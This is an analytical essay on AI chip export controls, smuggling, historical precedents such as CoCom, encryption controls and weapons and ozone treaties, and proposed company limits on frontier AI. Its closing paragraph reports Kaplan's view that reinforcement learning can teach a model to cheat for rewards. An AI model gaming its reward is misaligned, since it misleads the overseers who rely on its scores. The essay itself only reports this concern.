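An export control slows a foreign developer only if the developer needs the item, cannot make it and cannot buy it elsewhere. Advanced AI chips come close to meeting all three conditions. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield points out that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

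A country that can't buy chips will try to make them, so the United States and its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says these restrictions have kept China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, at the "7-nanometre" generation, which TSMC was using in 2018.

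### How the rules reach a factory in Taiwan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, lists advanced chips under the number 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. The main test is "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Exporting a data centre chip to China generally requires a licence if the chip scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

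How officials treat a licence application depends on the destination. For some countries they apply a "presumption of denial" and refuse nearly all applications. For others they decide case by case, and most sales to close allies need no licence.

The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made items whose makers used American technology, software or machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. It therefore reaches chips made in Taiwan, which a law covering only American goods would miss. The Bureau extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024).

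Enforcement depends heavily on sellers, who must refuse an order if they know the goods will go to a forbidden buyer. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls rely on several capabilities they do not provide, including ways to check who is using a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries.

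### Four years of changing rules

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Adds the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits |
| January 2025 | Announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, then relents in July |
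| May 2025 | Abandons the AI Diffusion Rule before its main duties begin |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and adds five countries to the licence requirement |

The H200 decision loosened the controls considerably on paper. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the decision could allow up to a million chips into China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), exporters have to show that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments from other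 countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips from Taiwan therefore go through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

Few of the Nvidia chips that the US had approved for export reached China, mainly because Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July an American official told Congress that the number so far was very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number looks high unless Nvidia had yet to record most of the sales, since $2.4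 billion would buy only about 100,000 chips at $25,000 each.

The November rule tightened the controls again. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that a frontier training run may take. Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

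McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the rules still let sellers supply Chinese companies inside the United States. McGuire expects Congress to pass several stricter laws by the end of the year, including one that would keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined an estimate based on indictments and press reports of missing chips with another based on the number and size of Chinese resellers. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, and most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling on a large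 scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests how chips may get past export controls. McGuire describes how a new Singaporean company took it over in November 2023, three weeks after the US government had barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner, although it had no customers and very little money. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence. Reporters later found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December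 that the company had no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), however, he conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China.

Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. Smuggled chips were about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, so China had about 9% of the world total, or roughly 2 million of 22 million H100 equivalents. About 1.3 million of those came from legal imports and China's own factories. If China would have had 20% of the total, or 4.4 million, without the controls, that left a shortfall of 3.1 million, and smuggling filled about a fifth of it. The 20% is a guess, and the estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

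### Whether Chinese developers slowed down

The controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Chinese suppliers are far from replacing it. David Feith, a former American security official, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, also blamed the shortage on Chinese developers' limited capital.

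Their models are much closer to the American ones than these figures suggest. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

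Better training methods help explain how so large a gap in chips can produce such a short delay. Suppose one country has *R* times as much compute as another, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. If both countries learn the methods, the poorer one can match the richer one's current model after

t = ln R / ln g years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. A country with a tenth of the compute would be delayed by about 25 months if *g* is 3 and about 7 months if *g* is 60. The delay would be shorter if that country were also adding chips.

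Some critics think the controls have helped China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that they "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers are learning to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek is the usual example. But it trained its well-known models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter controls that followed. American developers also have strong reasons to save compute, and they can apply DeepSeek's published methods to many more chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that scarcity may have increased the appeal of models that customers can download and run themselves.

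The controls have probably done more to strengthen China's chip industry than to weaken it, because they guarantee it customers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, but each processor also needs fast memory, which the United States restricts too. So far, the controls appear to have delayed Chinese developers by some months and given China a strong reason to build an industry that no foreign government can cut off.

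### Moving the lead from one country to another

A delay in China does not slow AI everywhere. Chip factories have struggled to meet demand, so a chip that China can't buy usually goes to someone else, often an American developer. The licence condition about supply to American customers is based on the same reasoning. Leakage, measured by the world's total AI computing, could approach 100%, as it did after China banned Bitcoin mining.

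Export controls may speed up American developers, both by leaving them more chips and because of how supporters argue for the controls. Supporters usually defend them as a way to win a race, and a government that wants to win has little reason to slow its own companies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the controls protect their advantage in compute.

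A lead could also make it safer for a country to be cautious. A country that is seven months ahead could spend up to seven months on extra testing without falling behind. But the controls do not require this, and the country's companies are also racing one another.

The controls could also make later restraint harder. Barnett warns that governments will struggle to limit AI if they lose track of chips or if many more companies learn to make them. Smuggling hides chips from officials, and a separate Chinese industry would end the concentration of suppliers that the controls depend on.

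### China's own controls

China can restrict exports too. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which are metals needed for chipmaking machines and many other products. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on them. Weeks later China and the United States agreed to a truce, and China suspended those controls for a year. The United States in turn suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule extending its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms (Federal Register, 2025).

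On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

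The exemptions matter a great deal because China's leading developers publish many of their best models. As long as they do, the draft would barely slow anyone abroad. But it would give the Chinese government a way to keep unpublished methods in the country if Chinese developers take the lead.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted items and enforced them through their own laws.

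Soviet computing fell well behind the West's. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, and their first copies appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. Western estimates in the 1980s put the lag at a few years for some chips and more than ten for the most powerful computers.

The embargo was only part of the reason. Soviet engineers had built respectable machines of their own in the 1960s, well over a decade into the embargo. The decision to copy IBM tied them to designs that were outdated by the time the copies worked, and factories with production quotas to meet had little reason to improve quality. The embargo probably made these weaknesses worse by keeping out machines and parts that could have compensated for them. Soviet agents got some equipment through. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized powerful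 American computers on their way to Moscow through front companies.

In the best-known breach, companies from two allied countries helped the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine of Japan sold it large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computers to control them. The export papers described a simpler machine that CoCom allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported the sale in 1985, and it became a public scandal in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned, and Congress restricted both companies' business in the United States. Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter, so experts disagree about how much the machines helped.

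CoCom lasted 44 years because its members feared the same enemy, and it closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. It also had to stop only small numbers of expensive machines, although the Toshiba case showed that one company in one allied country could undo the restraint of all the others.

### Encryption software

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, were easy to export. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers.

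Encryption software spread despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon circulating abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

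Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, ruling 2–1 that the export licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, which left no binding decision from that court. Later that year, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech.

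The controls delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products for some years, but they could not keep it from foreign governments or capable programmers. They also did lasting damage, because many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick them into using those keys.

### Chips and downloadable weights

Like the goods that CoCom controlled, chips are physical, few companies can make them, and customs officers can seize them. But Chinese companies buy far more chips than the Soviet Union ever bought milling machines, so smugglers can hide their shipments among legal ones. China also has many more capable private companies than the Soviet Union had. American controls still depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as CoCom depended on Japan and Norway.

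Published weights are much more like encryption software. Barnett puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The free speech argument may be weaker for weights than for source code, because people read source code to learn how a program works but don't read a model's billions of numbers. No American court has settled whether weights are protected speech.

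Unpublished model weights are easier to control than encryption was. A good mathematician could write an encryption program alone, but very few organisations can train a frontier model, and they can keep its weights on guarded computers. A government could forbid them to publish or transfer the weights. That would work only until a foreign developer published a comparable model, which Chinese developers now do within months. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The November 2026 rule removed that control category, although the Commerce Department had used export controls that June to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

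## Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the ozone layer

Unlike export controls, a treaty can restrain a government's own developers as well as foreign ones, if the governments concerned agree to it. Four treaties have imposed such restraints on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the gases that destroy the ozone layer. The ozone treaty nearly eliminated what it banned, but a founding member of the biological weapons treaty went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

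### How a treaty restrains its members

Governments negotiate and sign a treaty, and each then ratifies it under its own constitution. The treaty enters into force once enough of them have ratified it. This threshold protects early members from giving up weapons or chemicals that their rivals keep. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11, but those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

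Members then need a way to check on each other, such as written reports, inspectors or instruments. If one cheats, the others can cut off trade or aid, or go to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Many treaties also offer members technology, money or trade that outsiders cannot get.

A country can usually leave these treaties. The three weapons treaties require about three months' notice and a statement that, in the country's own judgment, "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. This omission matters more for a technology with large peaceful benefits than for biological weapons,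 which few people would want back.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

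The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and much of their work is accounting. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Accounts of a plant's plutonium rarely balance exactly, because nobody can measure plutonium perfectly while the plant is processing it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, then 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, satellite images and environmental samples, which can reveal traces of material that a plant should not contain.

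Accounting for nuclear material cannot reveal a plant the government has not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept wider inspections, but they can refuse.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

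The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could easily have built a bomb but had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Sweden was winding down its programme before the treaty existed. The treaty probably made such pressure more effective, because an ally could point to a signed promise. Inspections also gave nervous governments some evidence that their neighbours weren't building a bomb.

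India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not bind them. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended it just before it took effect, and left in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Finke notes that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, though their refusal has not affected North Korea's arsenal.

Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites that were under inspection. The dispute helped prevent agreement at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. It was the third review conference in a row to fail in this way. The five recognised nuclear powers agree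 on little else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The treaty stays in force without a conference document, but countries that gave up nuclear weapons have reason to doubt that the nuclear powers will keep their promise to disarm.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 members and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

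The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not send anyone to check. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

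The lack of inspections probably encouraged the cheating, because the Soviet government ran little risk of exposure and some of its scientists believed that the United States was cheating too. In fact, the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets and still miss violators. The second objection has some force, because a factory can use the same fermenter to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a government that destroys its stock can grow a new one from a single vial. No member has ever withdrawn from the convention, but a government that wants the weapons has little reason to leave a treaty that nobody enforces.

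### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has much stronger verification. Members must declare their weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit civilian plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Together, eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

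Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. An accuser might have to reveal how it knew about the site, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

Syria lied about its chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It had joined under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships and factories helped to destroy, and the OPCW (2025) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But government forces used sarin again in 2017, killing more than 80 people in one town, and repeatedly dropped chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting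 rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council.

Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014 but could not search freely until President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The treaty removed most of a large arsenal from a country at war, but did not stop its government from using what it had kept or could make from industrial chlorine.

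### From Oregon's spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays, which used about half of the CFCs made in the United States, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

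In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, though the ban took effect only in March 1977, according to Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prohibition on sale or promotion; exemption for medical use* (2021). The cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor also banned them. Federal officials moved more slowly. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that there was too little evidence to act, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The National Academy of Sciences backed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer in September 1976, and a month later two other agencies proposed a phase-out. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them two months later. Inhalers, some insecticides and a few other uses were exempt.

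By then companies had abandoned much of the market for CFC sprays. SC Johnson, which makes household sprays, dropped CFCs from its products worldwide in 1975 and advertised the fact. CFC releases from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before the federal ban began, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). It helped that a spray without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less, as the CPSC (1977) reported.

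Canada and Sweden also restricted CFC sprays, but most of Europe went on using them. World production fell for a few years and then rose again as demand grew for refrigerators, foam and cleaning solvents. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

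On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Its original targets were modest. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), members agreed to halve CFC production from its 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, used in fire extinguishers, in 1992.

### Why the ozone rules became stricter

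The protocol gave countries strong reasons to join. It banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 a fund paid their additional costs of complying, and members have just agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Every country in the world eventually joined, so companies had almost nowhere to move production legally.

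The protocol also has an unusual way of changing its limits. Members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every member without further ratification. In 1990 members voted to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which each country must ratify.

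Substitutes kept the cost of carrying out these votes low. In 1987 an expert team estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Even at the top of that range, the gas in a household refrigerator would cost only a few dollars. Companies also avoided the need for such chemicals in about 85% of former uses by switching to a different kind of technology, cutting leaks or ending the use, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Most of the remaining uses moved to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

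*The Green Spiral* (Kelsey, 2014) argues that the weak treaty of 1987 made the stricter ones possible. It led some CFC producers to invest in substitutes, and those companies then wanted tighter limits so that customers would have to buy the new products. Britain's industry invested early, and its government supported tighter limits sooner than France's did. In Kelsey's view, early climate treaties were too weak to start the same process in the United States and China. New evidence also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs in March 1988, days after a scientific panel linked them to ozone loss.

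Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover around the middle of the century.

The ozone treaty has had one large known breach. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam factories using the gas because it was cheap. China began a crackdown, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

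The evidence was in the air, so no country had to admit inspectors. But it took about six years to come to light, and much of the world has no monitoring stations close enough to find a source. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the network is shrinking. In November, members could not agree on how to add stations, even though they were still trying to explain a gap between the reported and measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23.

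### Whether the local bans led to the treaty

Local rules came first, then a national one, then a global one. If each step caused the next, the sequence would be some reason to think that county bans on data centres could lead to a treaty on AI.

Oregon's ban probably contributed little to the federal one. Oregon had about 1% of the US population, and its ban took effect only in March 1977, too late to explain most of the fall in CFC sprays. Federal officials were already studying the problem when Oregon acted. The state bans may have worked mainly as a threat, since companies selling nationwide did not want different rules in each state. Andersen and colleagues credit the boycotts and local bans together, but say they became more effective when SC Johnson and its rivals switched away from CFCs. Those companies were responding to the same scientific warning as the legislators.

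The federal ban had a clearer effect on the treaty, although at first it hindered agreement. In the early 1980s the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which would have required almost no change from them because they already had one. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which suited its producers because they had spare capacity. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention contained no limits.

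The threat of further national rules changed the American industry's position. An environmental group sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate the remaining uses of CFCs. American producers had lost much of their spray market in the 1970s while European competitors kept theirs. In September 1986 DuPont and the industry's main lobby group endorsed international limits. They might have done so anyway once the ozone hole became known, but the prospect of again being regulated alone gave them a commercial reason to want a treaty.

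Something similar could happen with AI, because a developer facing a costly American law would want foreign rivals to face the same rules. Complying with current state laws costs AI developers too little to have that effect, and a county that refuses a data centre gives the developer a reason to look for another.

### Where AI falls

| | Who can produce it | How visible it is | Substitutes | Military value |
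|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About a dozen countries can make the material | High for large plants | An ally's protection | Very high |
| Biological weapons | Thousands of laboratories | Very low | Other weapons | Doubtful |
| Chemical weapons | Thousands of chemical plants | Moderate | Conventional explosives | Low against a prepared army |
| CFCs | A few dozen companies in the 1980s | High, after a delay | Good and affordable | Very low |
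| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in two countries | Buildings are visible, their use is not | Few | High |

The small number of AI producers seems to make restraint easier. There are about as many frontier developers as there were CFC producers, and even fewer companies make their chips. But the number of capable developers will grow if training keeps getting cheaper, and a model with published weights can be copied without further production.

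It is less clear how easily violations of an AI treaty could be detected. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but an inspector outside can't tell whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that chips are harder to catch in transit, since border guards can detect the radiation from nuclear material. A secret training run also releases nothing like CFC-11 that could be detected in the air. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI, but Iraq and Syria both deceived inspectors about undeclared sites and weapons.

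AI differs from CFCs most in how hard it is to replace. People wanted cold food and hairspray and did not care which gas provided them, but users of advanced AI want the capability itself. Existing models and narrower systems, such as those that forecast hurricanes, could do some of what a more capable general model would do, so a treaty limiting only new frontier models would be easier to accept than one covering all AI. But it is hard to name a large company that would profit from stricter limits as makers of CFC substitutes did.

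AI is closest in military value to nuclear weapons, which the leading powers kept for themselves. A treaty that stopped all frontier development would require more of the United States and China than the NPT required of the nuclear powers. But rivals sometimes give up a weapon they value. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, and the agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side could check the other's compliance by watching its launch sites and radars by satellite.

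Finke adds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. The Montreal Protocol could start with weak limits because members had years to tighten them. Taking six years to discover a breach was tolerable for the ozone layer, but many generations of AI models would be released in that time. The protocol's voting rule may be the part most worth copying, because a compute threshold would need frequent changes, and a treaty would soon be out of date if every country had to ratify each change. However, governments accepted that rule for refrigerants, and they would give up more by letting a majority bind them on a technology their armed forces relied on.

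## Proposed agreements to limit AI among companies and among states

Some AI developers now want limits that their rivals would share, as DuPont did with CFCs. In June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). By December the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had both published proposals for limits, and researchers had drafted a treaty, but none of these efforts had led to anything binding.

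### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a condition for building smarter AI, which Altman and Brockman still think is imperative. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

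At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they could not control, but each chose its own threshold. Altman and Brockman want a common threshold so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and a shared rule would have held its rivals back too.

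Their suggested measure, perplexity, comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It applies to pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for good answers. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

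OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

The pace of improvement makes it hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, companies would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below their current loss. At the new rate they would take about four months, which is not long to invent and test a better way of monitoring models.

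### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a score of 0.8 at one company is not equivalent to 0.8 at another. Loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a broader index of capability.

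A company that had reached a limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than more pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to cheat.

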